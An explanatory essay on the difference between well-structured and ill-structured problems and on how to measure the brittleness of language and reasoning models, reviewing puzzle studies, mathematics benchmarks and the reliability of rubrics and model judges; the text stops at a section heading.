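# How well machine reasoning holds up on ill-structured problems

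## Well-structured and ill-structured problems

Researchers who study problem solving in psychology, education and computer science commonly sort problems by how much the solver is given at the start. A well-structured problem has a starting point, a set of permitted moves, a goal, and a definite test for whether a proposed solution is right. Sudoku puzzles and school algebra exercises are well-structured. In an ill-structured problem, at least one of those parts is missing, vague or in dispute, and the solver has to supply it. Designing a house, setting a city's budget and much of military campaign planning are ill-structured problems.

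The distinction between well-structured and ill-structured problems developed alongside early artificial intelligence programs in the 1960s. It matters again because AI systems have become extremely good at well-structured problems, but that success does not establish how reliable they are on ill-structured ones. A system can be brittle, meaning that its performance drops sharply after a change that a competent solver would handle. Losing a clear goal or some of the facts may be such a change.

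### A convoy and a river

A headquarters might give a planner two tasks. The first is to move twelve loaded trucks from a depot to a forward base over a road network the planner knows completely. The second is to delay an enemy force at a river with whatever is available.

The convoy problem starts with twelve trucks at the depot, weighing 24 tonnes each and ready at 04:00. The permitted moves are the roads, each with a length, a speed and a weight limit. The goal is the earliest possible arrival, and the planner can compare routes by arithmetic. If the northern road is 60 kilometres long with a speed of 40 kilometres an hour, and the southern road is 90 kilometres long with a speed of 45, the trips take 90 and 120 minutes. But the northern road crosses a bridge that bears only 20 tonnes, so the trucks must go south and arrive at 06:00. Anyone working from the same data gets the same answer.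 With ten thousand roads, the planner would want a computer and a standard shortest-path algorithm, but the problem would still be well-structured.

In the river example, every part of the problem is incompletely specified. The planner knows only some of the starting point, since scouts saw a column yesterday but nobody has checked the fords since the rain. The planner also can't list everything covered by "whatever is available", because a farmer's tractors become a resource only once somebody has thought of a use for them. The set of permitted moves therefore has no boundary, and the order leaves unclear whether even some obvious moves are allowed, such as destroying a bridge that civilians need to reach a hospital or that friendly troops will need next week.

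The goal is just as open. If the delay is meant to let a neighbouring unit withdraw, six hours may be plenty, and the bridge has to stand until that unit is across. If it is meant to protect a city until reinforcements arrive, six hours is a failure. A staff would draw up several courses of action (candidate plans for reaching the commander's goal) and argue about them, but no program could test whether one of them was correct. Even the outcome would be weak evidence of whether the plan worked. The enemy may have arrived late because of the plan or because it ran out of fuel, and nobody can run the day again with a different plan.

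### Reitman's open constraints

The psychologist Walter Reitman gave the first extensive account of ill-structured problems, which he called ill-defined. *On fugues and functionalism* (2020) recounts that around 1960 he and his co-investigator Marta Sánchez tape-recorded a subject thinking aloud while composing a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up one theme in turn, at the piano. Reitman then searched the 150-page transcript for ideas for a computer model, Argus. He meant it to complement the General Problem Solver, a program by his colleagues Herbert Simon and Allen Newell at the Carnegie Institute of Technology.

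This work produced the idea of open constraints, which Reitman presented in *Heuristic Decision Procedures, Open Constraints and the Structure of Ill-Defined Problems* (1964). He uses "constraint" broadly, to mean anything that enters into the definition of a problem. An open constraint is one that nobody has fully specified. Simon, in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), quotes Reitman's remark that a composer begins with hardly any constraints. The main one is that the result must be a fugue, and that constraint is open. The composer generates the rest along the way. "Fugue" turns into exposition, development and conclusion, "exposition" turns into thematic material and countermaterial, and each step brings new requirements.

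On this account, much of solving an ill-structured problem consists of closing constraints. Two composers who close them differently will write different fugues, and both may be good. So ill-structured problems are often open-ended too. They have many acceptable answers, which people judge by quality rather than against an answer key.

### Simon's case against a sharp boundary

Simon built on Reitman's analysis to argue that no real boundary separates the two kinds of problem. He began with a demanding list of what people had at one time or another required of a well-structured problem:

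1. a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, and a mechanical way to apply it;
2. a problem space, meaning a representation that can hold the starting state, the goal and every state that the solver might reach or consider on the way;
3. a representation of the moves, including illegal ones that the solver may want to consider;
4. room in one or more such spaces for any knowledge that the solver can acquire about the problem;
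5. where the problem involves acting on the world, a completely accurate account of what the actions do there;
6. all of this with practicable amounts of computation and search.

Simon's argument rests mainly on the last requirement. Every chess position has a best move in principle, but no program can search far enough to find it in general. A chess program instead maximizes an approximate score, and the move with the highest score may still lose. Chess engines have since become stronger than any human player, but they still rely on approximate scores. A move in a real game also cannot be taken back, and the opponent often replies differently than the program predicted, so the program has to keep redefining the problem as it plays. Simon calls the choice of a single move well-structured "in the small" and the whole game ill-structured "in the large". Chess is still well-structured under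 the plain four-part definition, because checkmate is a definite test, but Simon is describing a solver with limited powers, which cannot apply that test until the game is nearly over.

Even theorem proving can be ill-structured, although a program can check a finished proof line by line. A mathematician may find the proof by stepping outside the formal language, by working with a model such as a truth table, or by analogy with another theorem. If a problem counts as well-structured only when all such resources are listed in advance, finding a proof is ill-structured for any solver who has a new idea halfway through. Simon concluded that most problems start out ill-structured and become well-structured only when somebody prepares them for a solver.

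Simon then asked how an ordinary problem-solving program could make progress on an ill-structured problem. The General Problem Solver needed a description of the goal, terms for describing states, operators that change one state into another, and a table that matched each kind of difference between states with operators likely to reduce it. An architect designing an original house has almost none of this. The client gives a number of rooms and a budget, which the architect multiplies by 1.5 or 2 before accepting it. There is no criterion yet for a good house, and the conceivable materials Simon lists range from reinforced concrete to ice and camel hides.

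The architect can still begin, because the word "house" calls up knowledge from memory. A house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating. Heating brings further requirements, such as keeping the house at 70 degrees Fahrenheit when it is 5 below zero outside. The architect then has an engineering calculation with a definite test. Simon proposed a machine that likewise alternates between solving problems and retrieving knowledge. A problem solver like his and Newell's works on the current well-structured subproblem, while a second mechanism recognizes familiar features and retrieves relevant knowledge from a large long-term memory, which changes the problem.

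Organisations do something similar. His example was the British Admiralty's process for designing a battleship, which Sir Oswyn Murray had described some fifty years earlier. The First Sea Lord specified speed, armour and armament in general terms. Some fourteen departments, including the constructors, the engineers and the ordnance, torpedo and signals staffs, then worked on their own parts. Each department had a fairly well-structured task, but the process as a whole met none of the six requirements.

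This method works on the river order up to a point. The planner asks the commander what the delay is for and learns that a friendly unit must be across by 18:00, so the goal now includes a specific time. Working out how soon the engineers' trucks can reach the bridge is the convoy problem again. Simon also described how the method goes wrong. A solver who works part by part tends to neglect the connections between parts. Here, the engineers might destroy the bridge on schedule while the friendly unit is still on the far bank. A later step can also undo an earlier one without anyone noticing, and some criteria never come to mind.

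Simon's boldest conjecture is that ill-structured problems may differ from well-structured ones only in the size of the relevant knowledge base, so AI would need no new kind of mechanism for them. He acknowledged that the programs of his day lacked the very large memory his scheme required. He also left understanding natural language and perceiving the outside world beyond the scope of his paper, and these are two of the harder things that the river order demands. His own theory gives another reason for caution, because a solver fits new information into the formats it already has, and so tends to keep its existing formulation of the problem and to perceive a tidier world than the real one.

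### Wicked problems

Rittel and Webber posed a stronger challenge the same year in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called the problems of social policy "wicked" and contrasted them with the "tame" problems that science had developed to deal with. They argued that nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, and that a pluralistic society has no undisputed public good against which to measure a solution.

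In a dispute over a town budget, for example, the starting figures may be exact, the law may fix what the council can tax and spend, and a spreadsheet can confirm that a plan balances. But the council members disagree about what the money is for. Some think fairness means spending equally on every resident, while others think it means spending more on those who have less, and there is no objective definition of equity to settle the question. As Rittel and Webber put it, policies of this sort cannot be meaningfully correct or false. A vote will end the dispute, but it only shows which plan has more supporters.

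Simon's paper does not address this argument, and it does not arise in his examples. When the Admiralty's departments clashed, they chose the compromises that would least impair the value of the ship, and a Board then approved the result. Choosing this way presupposes rough agreement on what the ship was for. An architect who lacks a constraint can recall it, look it up or ask the client, but the council has no existing agreement to find. If it divides the budget into departments, its members can have the same quarrel over each of a dozen smaller budgets.

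Rittel and Webber went too far, though, in claiming that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail. They accepted that it can make sense to talk of an optimal solution once people have imposed severe qualifications, and much useful analysis does impose them. Engineers, for example, can estimate what a flood wall will cost and how many homes it will protect without deciding who deserves protection. Their argument still supports a distinction between a missing goal and a disputed one. The purpose of the delay at the river is merely missing, and a call to the commander can supply it. Whether an extra hour is worth the hospital's bridge is closer to a wicked question. The commander can decide what the staff will do about it, but that authority doesn't make the answer right.

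### Structure, difficulty and uncertainty

Lack of structure is easy to confuse with other sources of difficulty, and some textbook definitions encourage the confusion. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems*, a guide for teachers, defines a well-structured problem as one that yields a right answer when the solver applies an appropriate algorithm, and gives unit conversion and the trajectory of a rocket as examples. This definition works for homework, but it would exclude Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which has gone without a proof for more than 250 years. The conjecture is very difficult, but it is well-structured because its statement is precise, the axioms and rules of inference are fixed, and a program can check any proposed proof. Deciding which conjecture deserves ten years of a career is much less well-structured.

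Poker shows that a problem can be uncertain and still well structured. The players cannot see one another's cards, but they know which 52 cards exist and what every bet is worth. The two-player game even has a definite mathematical target, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. With more players, the best play depends more on how the others behave, and the target is less clearly defined. The military planner at the river faces deeper uncertainty, since he or she cannot list everything the enemy might do, let alone assign odds to it.

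Ambiguity is a mild lack of structure that can usually be fixed. "How far is it from Portland to Springfield?" could refer to several pairs of cities in the United States, but the distance for any pair can be found on a map, so it is enough to ask the speaker which cities they mean. Other problems are ill-posed, which means that their conditions are missing or contradictory and leave no solution or more than one. Structure doesn't depend on length. Adding up a million numbers takes a person months but is perfectly well-structured, while "Should the town close the library or the pool?" is ill-structured even though it fits on one line.

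Medical diagnosis combines features of well-structured and ill-structured problems. The patient's history has gaps, every test costs money and may do harm, and the goal shifts between naming the disease and making the patient feel better. A biopsy sometimes settles the diagnosis, but some patients recover without anyone learning what was wrong. An exam question on the same disease is well-structured because it lists the relevant findings and gives four options to choose from. A high mark on such questions is stronger evidence of medical knowledge than of skill in the clinic, where a doctor has to decide which findings to look for.

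The most detailed classification of problems comes from education. Jonassen (2000), in *Toward a Design Theory of Problem Solving*, treated structuredness, complexity and abstractness as separate ways problems differ. According to a summary on Pressbooks, he collected hundreds of problems, analysed what each demands of the solver, and sorted them repeatedly until eleven types remained. They run from logical puzzles, algorithms and story problems at the well-structured end, through rule-using, decision-making and troubleshooting, to case analysis, design and dilemmas at the ill-structured end. Around the middle are diagnosis combined with treatment and what he called strategic performance, which the table in Funke's *Komplexes Problemlösen* describes as applying tactics in real time to carry out a strategy while keeping track of the situation. The convoy fits among the well-structured types.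 The river order is part design problem and part strategic performance, and it also includes a dilemma about the bridge.

Such mixtures seem to be normal. Strobel's *Compound Problem Solving*, which included a case study of a steel engineer, reports that real-world problems are likely to combine several of the types. Placing a task at a single point on the scale can therefore mislead, and asking which part of it lacks structure is often more informative. Jonassen and Hung's later *All Problems are Not Equal* (2008) treats structuredness, alongside complexity, as one component of difficulty. That is sensible for teachers choosing problems for a class, but structuredness and difficulty are better kept apart when judging machines, because a program may prove a research-level theorem more easily than it completes an ordinary planning task that a junior officer handles every week.

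### Language models and reasoning models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece and adding it to the text. Developers train it further to follow instructions and answer questions. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have also trained to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Much of this training uses verifiable rewards, which are training signals the model receives when a program can confirm that its answer is right. The transcript of Reitman's composer is also a reasoning trace. Both kinds of trace call for some care, because a person's spoken thoughts and a model's text may be incomplete records of how the answer was produced.

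Simon's picture of a serial solver attached to an enormous memory fits reasoning models surprisingly well. They take instructions in ordinary language, write one piece of text after another, work from a limited amount of text at a time, and draw on far more knowledge than any system could in 1973. The resemblance is loose, because Simon had explicit symbols and rules in mind, but researchers can now test his conjecture on systems with the large memory that his own programs lacked.

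The strongest systems of late 2026 perform very well on well-structured problems. FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, with answers that a program can check, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, put the best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 at about 5 per cent. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, has now scored 97.6 per cent and gone on to solve the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch has declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the best models. The first score comes from the launch set of 50 problems and the second from a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI (June 2026), in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, released the corrected set as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, so problems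 with checkable answers can still contain errors. The improvement is still very large, but mathematicians had already prepared these problems by choosing the questions, fixing the terms and making sure that each had an answer to check.

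## What brittleness is and how to measure it without an answer key

Brittleness is how much a model's performance on carefully prepared problems drops when those problems are prepared differently. Measuring it takes two scores, one from before the change and one from after, so a single score, high or low, does not show whether a model is brittle. A model that answers 40 of 100 planning questions well, and still answers 40 well after an editor rewords them all, is weak but robust. A model that drops from 90 to 45 is brittle, even though it still scores higher than the first model on the reworded questions.

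### Relative loss

The simplest measure is the relative loss, which is the share of the original score that disappears:

relative loss = (score before the change − score after the change) / score before the change

A fall in score from 95 to 90 is a relative loss of about 5 per cent (5/95), and so is a fall from 60 to 57 (3/60). A fall from 60 to 36 is a loss of 40 per cent (24/60), and most people would call that brittle if only the wording had changed.

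Dividing by the starting score puts strong and weak models on one scale, but it hides how sharply errors increase. The fall from 95 to 90 doubles the number of wrong answers, from 5 in a hundred to 10, while the fall from 60 to 57 only raises it from 40 to 43. Somebody who acts on every answer without checking will notice the first change much more. Guessing also distorts the measure. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing earns about 25 points, so a model that falls from 60 to 36 has lost 24 of the 35 points it had above guessing, or 69 per cent. A relative loss should therefore always appear next to the two scores it was calculated from.

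Averages can also hide unreliability. Suppose a test words each problem in five ways, and a model gets 90 per cent of the problems right in each wording. If its errors on different wordings are independent, it will get all five wordings right on only about 59 per cent of problems (0.9⁵). Real errors are seldom independent. If the model fails on the same problems whatever the wording, that share is 90 per cent, and if it never fails on more than one wording of a problem, the share is 50 per cent. The average is 90 per cent in all three cases, so researchers need to keep the result for each wording of each problem.

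How to interpret a drop in performance depends on the change that caused it. Changing a name or reordering sentences leaves the problem the same, so any drop larger than chance would explain is a sign of brittleness. Removing a fact or the goal makes the problem harder for people too, so only the part of the drop that a competent solver would have avoided is a sign of brittleness.

### The same puzzle with different numbers

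Brittleness also occurs on well-structured problems. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) tested models on one short puzzle. Given how many brothers and sisters Alice has, the model must work out how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, since Alice is his sister too. They wrote four versions that differ only in the numbers of siblings, which are all small, and collected at least 30 answers for every combination of model, version and prompt style.

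GPT-4 answered each version 60 times. It was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother, a relative loss in accuracy of nearly 100 per cent from a change that most people would hardly notice. Its average over the versions and the main prompt styles was 48 per cent, which on its own would suggest that it was unreliable on every version. GPT-4o averaged 59 per cent and Claude 3 Opus 51, while most of the other conventional models stayed below 40 and several never gave a correct answer.

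The control questions are the best part of the design. The researchers asked how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls are in the same family. The last question needs the same sum as the original puzzle. Models that had scored close to zero did well on these questions, and most of the variation between versions disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, handle family relations and add, but they failed to work out which sum the original question required.

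Familiarity with a puzzle can hide this weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the puzzle became public, solved the original reliably but did badly on a close, not yet public variant that mentions both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original had leaked into its training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. It went from almost no correct answers to nearly all correct on most versions, but still failed on the variant. This makes a leak a plausible explanation for Claude's result but doesn't prove that one happened.

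Reasoning models did better on average, but their scores still varied widely from version to version. The researchers tested them on six versions of a variant about male and female friends, which explicitly states that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. The table lists some of the results alongside scores on MATH-500, a collection of much harder competition-style problems.

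| Model | MATH-500, per cent correct | Friends puzzle, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

Two of OpenAI's closed models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70 per cent on this puzzle and two harder ones, and their scores varied little between versions of each puzzle. Nobody outside the company can rule out that the puzzles leaked into the models' training data. The newest closed model in the study dates from January 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their variations are not diverse enough. The method is still useful because it can expose a weakness that a high benchmark score conceals.

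### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

A more famous claim about well-structured problems came from researchers at Apple in June 2025, and parts of it have not held up. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be increased in a controlled way. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023. A simulator checked every move. The researchers took 25 answers per model at each size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

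On small puzzles, ordinary language models matched or beat reasoning models. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and beyond a certain size the accuracy of both fell to about zero. Near that size the reasoning models began to write shorter reasoning traces, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt did not help, even though they then only had to carry it out.

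*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised two main objections. One was that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Six or more pairs cannot get across in a boat that holds three people, yet Apple's researchers marked the models wrong for failing to solve those puzzles. This objection was correct. The revised Apple paper drops those sizes but notes that most of the failures begin at three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 moves.

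Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The large puzzles are easier than they sound because two complete pairs can row over and one pair can bring the boat back. Repeating this moves everybody without separating an actor from their agent. There is no such routine for the smaller boat.

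Lawsen's other objection was that the Tower of Hanoi answers were too long to write out. Some models stopped partway with a remark about keeping the answer short. But at Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before nine. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, too early for a shortage of space to explain. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) found no truncated answers with a budget of 30,000 tokens. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini still faltered at around eight disks.

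The models did much better when Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, with very high accuracy in a small number of trials. This separates knowing a procedure from carrying it out hundreds of times without error, but such programs are common in textbooks, so a model may have recalled one.

Small errors that build up could produce the appearance of a collapse. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.9999, it has a 37 per cent chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that this simple multiplication fits real results poorly, because the errors are correlated. In their account, slight inaccuracies in how the model attends to earlier text accumulate with the length of the task, and the output goes wrong once the total passes a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable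 numbers, a noise rate r and the number of directions in which an error can push the output. With two such directions it reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. With an illustrative r of 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 6 per cent at 400. The noise rate never changes, but a graph of these scores would look like a sudden breakdown. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight repetitive tasks with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It mostly fitted well, with systematic deviations in some cases and a complete failure in one.

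Newer models still show the effect when they work without tools. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extended this kind of testing to nine puzzle families and to models such as GPT-5 Pro. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on circuit problems that required increasing numbers of successive steps. Without tools, Sol solved all ten problems at a depth of 15 and Opus solved six, but both models' accuracy collapsed at depths of 127 and 255. When they could run code, both solved all ten depth-15 problems and did far better on the deeper ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system built from language models completed a Tower of Hanoi task of about a million moves without a mistake.

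Shojaee and colleagues object that tools would defeat the purpose, as a calculator would in a test of mental arithmetic. That is fair if the aim is to study what a model can do unaided, but a headquarters would let its planning system run code. The result still supports a narrower conclusion, that language models are unreliable at carrying out long, exact procedures by themselves. It is also an awkward example of brittleness, because going from five disks to eight makes the task about eight times as long, and a person writing out 255 moves might make a mistake too.

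### Scoring answers that have no key

In all of these experiments, the researchers could check each answer against a known solution or a simulator. The order to delay an enemy at a river comes with neither. To score answers to problems like this, researchers rely on expert panels, rubrics, model judges or later outcomes, each of which can mislead.

A panel of experts reads the answers, preferably without knowing who or what wrote them. Experts can notice a flaw that nobody thought to list in advance. But they disagree with one another, and they may reward polished prose or the solution they would have chosen. If one officer grades the human plans and another grades the machine's, the difference in scores may come only from how the two officers grade. Having several people grade the same answers shows how much they disagree, but it won't expose a mistake they all share, as they might if they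 all learned the same doctrine.

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer, such as a plan written for a war college examination. It makes grading more consistent, but whoever writes it has to choose the criteria, and in Reitman's terms that closes constraints the problem left open. A plan that closes them differently may lose marks for being original.

*OmniBench* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical scoring system of this kind, built for 1,267 questions in Chinese. It marks most criteria from 1 to 5, averages the marks and rescales the average linearly to a score from 0 to 100. A plan with four 4s therefore scores 75, and so does a plan with three 5s and a 1. If the 1 is for blowing up the bridge while friendly troops are still on the far bank, the second plan is useless. A rubric for such plans needs some criteria where high marks elsewhere can't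 make up for a failure.

The same benchmark shows how preparing a test can remove the difficulty it was meant to measure. Most of its questions came from real users, but a filter kept only those with a clear subject and an explicit intent. For many of the open questions, several language models wrote reference answers, another model merged these into a standard answer, and that answer was turned into a checklist, with human review at the end. The checklist may therefore give no credit for a correct point that all the reference models missed.

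A model judge is a language model that grades the answers of other models. It can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may miss the same errors as the models it grades, and it may give higher scores to certain styles or lengths. Wang and colleagues use several model judges and report a close match with human judgment (Kendall's tau-b of 0.851). This statistic compares two rankings and ranges from −1, when they put every pair of items in the opposite order, to 1, when they put every pair in the same order. If there are no ties, 0.851 means that the judges and the humans agree on the order of about 93 per cent of pairs.

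That is strong agreement, but a ranking statistic depends only on the order of the scores, so a judge that added 20 points to every answer would still get a perfect 1. This matters for brittleness because a judge that inflates the scores of vague or incomplete answers more than others would shrink the measured loss. The figure also comes from general questions of the sort people ask online, so it is weak evidence of how well a model judge would agree with experienced officers on a campaign plan.

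Later outcomes are an unreliable test of a plan when there are few cases, because luck also affects the result. Suppose a good plan succeeds 70 per cent of the time and a mediocre one 50 per cent. If each is tried once, the good plan does better in only 35 per cent of cases. Both succeed or both fail in 50 per cent, and the mediocre plan does better in 15 per cent. Outcomes become informative over many comparable cases, which weather forecasters have but military planners mostly lack. Partial outcomes can also mislead. For example, software often passes its automatic tests and then fails a human review.

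### Two case studies in unreliable scoring

*Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026), a workshop paper from IBM Research, examines how much these errors matter in practice. Its first case study covers complex instruction following, where a model must satisfy several connected requirements at once. IFEval, one of the main benchmarks, checks mechanical rules such as length or the presence of a keyword. Zhou and Shbita ran a dummy program that replied "AAA" to everything, and it scored 17.55, compared with 19.72 for GPT-2, a very old language model. Because IFEval hardly checks content, an answer can earn marks while ignoring the request.

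Benchmarks that use model judges do assess content, but their scores are somewhat noisy. On ComplexBench, scores varied by up to 2 per cent when the same judge regraded the same answers, and by 2 to 4 per cent between the English and Chinese versions. Changes in wording can have a much larger effect. Zhou and Shbita cite a finding by Dong and colleagues that reordering or rephrasing the instructions can cut IFEval scores by up to 61.8 per cent. That is a worst case, but judge noise doesn't explain it, because a program can check whether answers follow IFEval's rules.

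In the second case study, models turn a written description into a sequence diagram, which shows who sends what to whom and in what order. One description can have several good diagrams. Two models scored each diagram on criteria that included syntax, logic and completeness. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised the logic score of Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct from 67.71 to 80.58, and that of Granite 3.3-8B-Instruct from 58.90 to 73.90, but the combined scores fell. The examples improved the diagrams' logic but made them worse in other ways, and a reader who saw only the combined scores would have missed the improvement.

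Zhou and Shbita recommend using ordinary programs to check whatever a program can decide, such as whether a diagram's syntax is valid, and using model judges only for narrow questions about the rest. They also want benchmarks to include paraphrases and to publish the score for each criterion. This advice is sensible and would also apply to military plans, where a program can check whether the trucks are too heavy for a bridge and people can debate whether to hold it. The study mostly reviews existing benchmarks, and its diagram experiment uses only two small models, so it is better evidence about scoring than about what the best systems can do.

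### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model copes worse than staff officers when an order leaves out its purpose. The researcher writes each order in two versions, one with the purpose and one without, and tests the model and the officers on both. Without the purpose, the model's average score falls from 80 to 48, a relative loss of 40 per cent. If the officers fall from 75 to 60, they lose only 20 per cent, and the model is more brittle than they are. If they fall from 75 to 45, they also lose 40 per cent, and the more likely explanation is that the orders became harder for everyone.

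The comparison works only if the two versions match in everything except the missing purpose. Subtracting a model's score on campaign planning from its score on research mathematics doesn't measure brittleness, because the tasks also differ in subject, length and difficulty. Nezhurina and colleagues' puzzles are well matched because only the numbers change. Shojaee and colleagues designed their puzzles to get harder, so those test the effect of difficulty instead.

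Human baselines are the most common omission. Nezhurina and colleagues say that adults can easily solve their puzzle, which is surely true of most adults given time, but they don't report a measured rate. The Apple experiments compare models only with other models. This gap is minor for a riddle about siblings but serious for an ill-structured problem, because nobody knows in advance how much a good planner's work suffers when half the facts are missing.

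The loss also has to be larger than the noise. If regrading the same answers can move a score by 2 points, a fall from 60 to 57 means little, but a fall from 60 to 36 is convincing. Running few trials also adds noise. With 30 answers and a true success rate of one half, the measured rate will usually be within 18 percentage points of the true rate, and with ten answers, within about 31. GPT-4's swing from almost 0 to almost 100 per cent far exceeds these margins, but with ten trials per puzzle size, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues can locate a breaking point only roughly. Reports of model-judged scores often leave out the judge's noise, which can be measured just by grading the same answers twice.

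Finally, the problems must be new to the model. If its training data included the original version but not the altered one, the drop in performance measures memory as much as brittleness, as the Llama experiment demonstrated. Updating the problems frequently helps but is hard to sustain. Wang and colleagues refresh their news questions every week, but those questions make up 4 per cent of the benchmark.

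Many benchmarks do not meet these conditions because they contain only one version of each problem, usually the complete one, so there is no score after the change to compare with the score before it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that real users often leave their requests underspecified, while evaluations have mostly used single, fully specified instructions.

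## Recognising a problem that is incomplete, contradictory or unstated

A benchmark that contains only complete problems cannot measure whether a model notices when a problem is flawed. A solver may have to recognise that a problem has no solution as stated, ask for a missing fact, or find a problem that nobody has named. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. In many of the tests, every item contains a flaw or a trap, so a model that suspected everything would do well.

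### Noticing that a problem has no solution

Suppose the convoy order had required the trucks to arrive by 05:30. The order would be ill-posed, because the northern road is fast enough but its bridge is too weak, and trucks taking the southern road would not arrive until 06:00. A competent planner would report the conflict and offer the later arrival, while a careless one would pick the northern road because it is the only one that meets the deadline.

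The VCSearch paper, first posted in 2024, was an early account of this issue in language models. Its benchmark, PMC, consists of mathematics problems with missing or contradictory conditions. The paper describes a trade-off between solving sound problems and rejecting unsolvable ones. Its proposed method, VCSearch, expresses a problem as variables and constraints in a formal language, which makes defects easier to detect. This would work for the convoy, but nobody could express the river order this way without first deciding most of what it leaves open.

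Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Soohak*, tested the same ability on much harder mathematics. They commissioned new problems, mostly from mathematicians, and rejected those that contained a contradiction, lacked an assumption or had no unique answer. They then made 99 of the rejected problems into a separate test. The flaws were mistakes that the problem writers themselves had missed, so the test is more realistic than one with planted errors.

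A model gets credit only if it identifies the flaw. It gets none for a specific answer or for a refusal that does not engage with the mathematics. Eleven models each tried every problem three times. The table lists six of these models, with their scores on the benchmark's 340 sound research-level problems for comparison.

| Model | Sound problems solved, average try (%) | Flaws identified, average try (%) | Flaws identified at least once in three tries (%) |
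|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 9.6 | 49.5 | 73.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.3 | 43.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5 | 26.4 | 43.1 | 61.6 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 30.4 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4 | 26.6 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

The paper's main result, that no model exceeded 50 per cent, is an average over all tries. Six of the eleven models exceeded 50 per cent when only one of three tries had to succeed. GLM-5 found the flaw at least once in 74 per cent of the problems but in only 49 per cent of its tries, so it often missed a flaw that it was able to find, and a user who asks only once cannot tell whether it has done so.

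Models that solved more sound problems were not always better at recognising flawed ones. Gemini-3-Pro solved three times as many sound problems as GLM-5 but identified fewer flaws. Qwen3-235B solved nearly as many sound problems as GLM-5 but almost always answered the flawed ones.

More computation helped models solve sound problems but did not reliably help them find the flaws in flawed ones. When Son and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-120B from medium to high, the share of sound problems it solved at least once in three tries rose from 18.5 to 26.5 per cent. A limit five times as long raised that to 29.7 per cent. With the same changes, the share of flaws it found fell from 60.6 to 52.5 per cent, then rose to 55.6. These differences amount to eight and three problems out of 99, so they may be noise and don't establish that thinking longer does harm. Qwen3-235B found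 nine flaws with the longer limit, up from five. Larger models in the Qwen3 family did not improve steadily either. The smallest found 11 per cent of the flaws, the next two found 5 per cent each, the 32-billion-parameter model found 28 per cent, and the 235-billion-parameter model found 5 per cent.

Son and colleagues leave the cause to future work. One possible explanation is that extra steps help a model find an answer but don't make it more likely to check whether one exists.

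All 99 problems are flawed, so the score alone cannot distinguish a model that detects flaws from one that tends to reject any problem. Five human teams took part in the study but worked on a different sample of problems, so there is no human score for finding the flaws. The models are also at least one generation behind the best of late 2026. The result is good evidence that solving problems and rejecting flawed ones are separate skills, but much weaker evidence about how often current systems fail to notice a flaw. The same issue arises in WARBENCH, a military benchmark, with missing and conflicting intelligence.

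### Asking for what is missing

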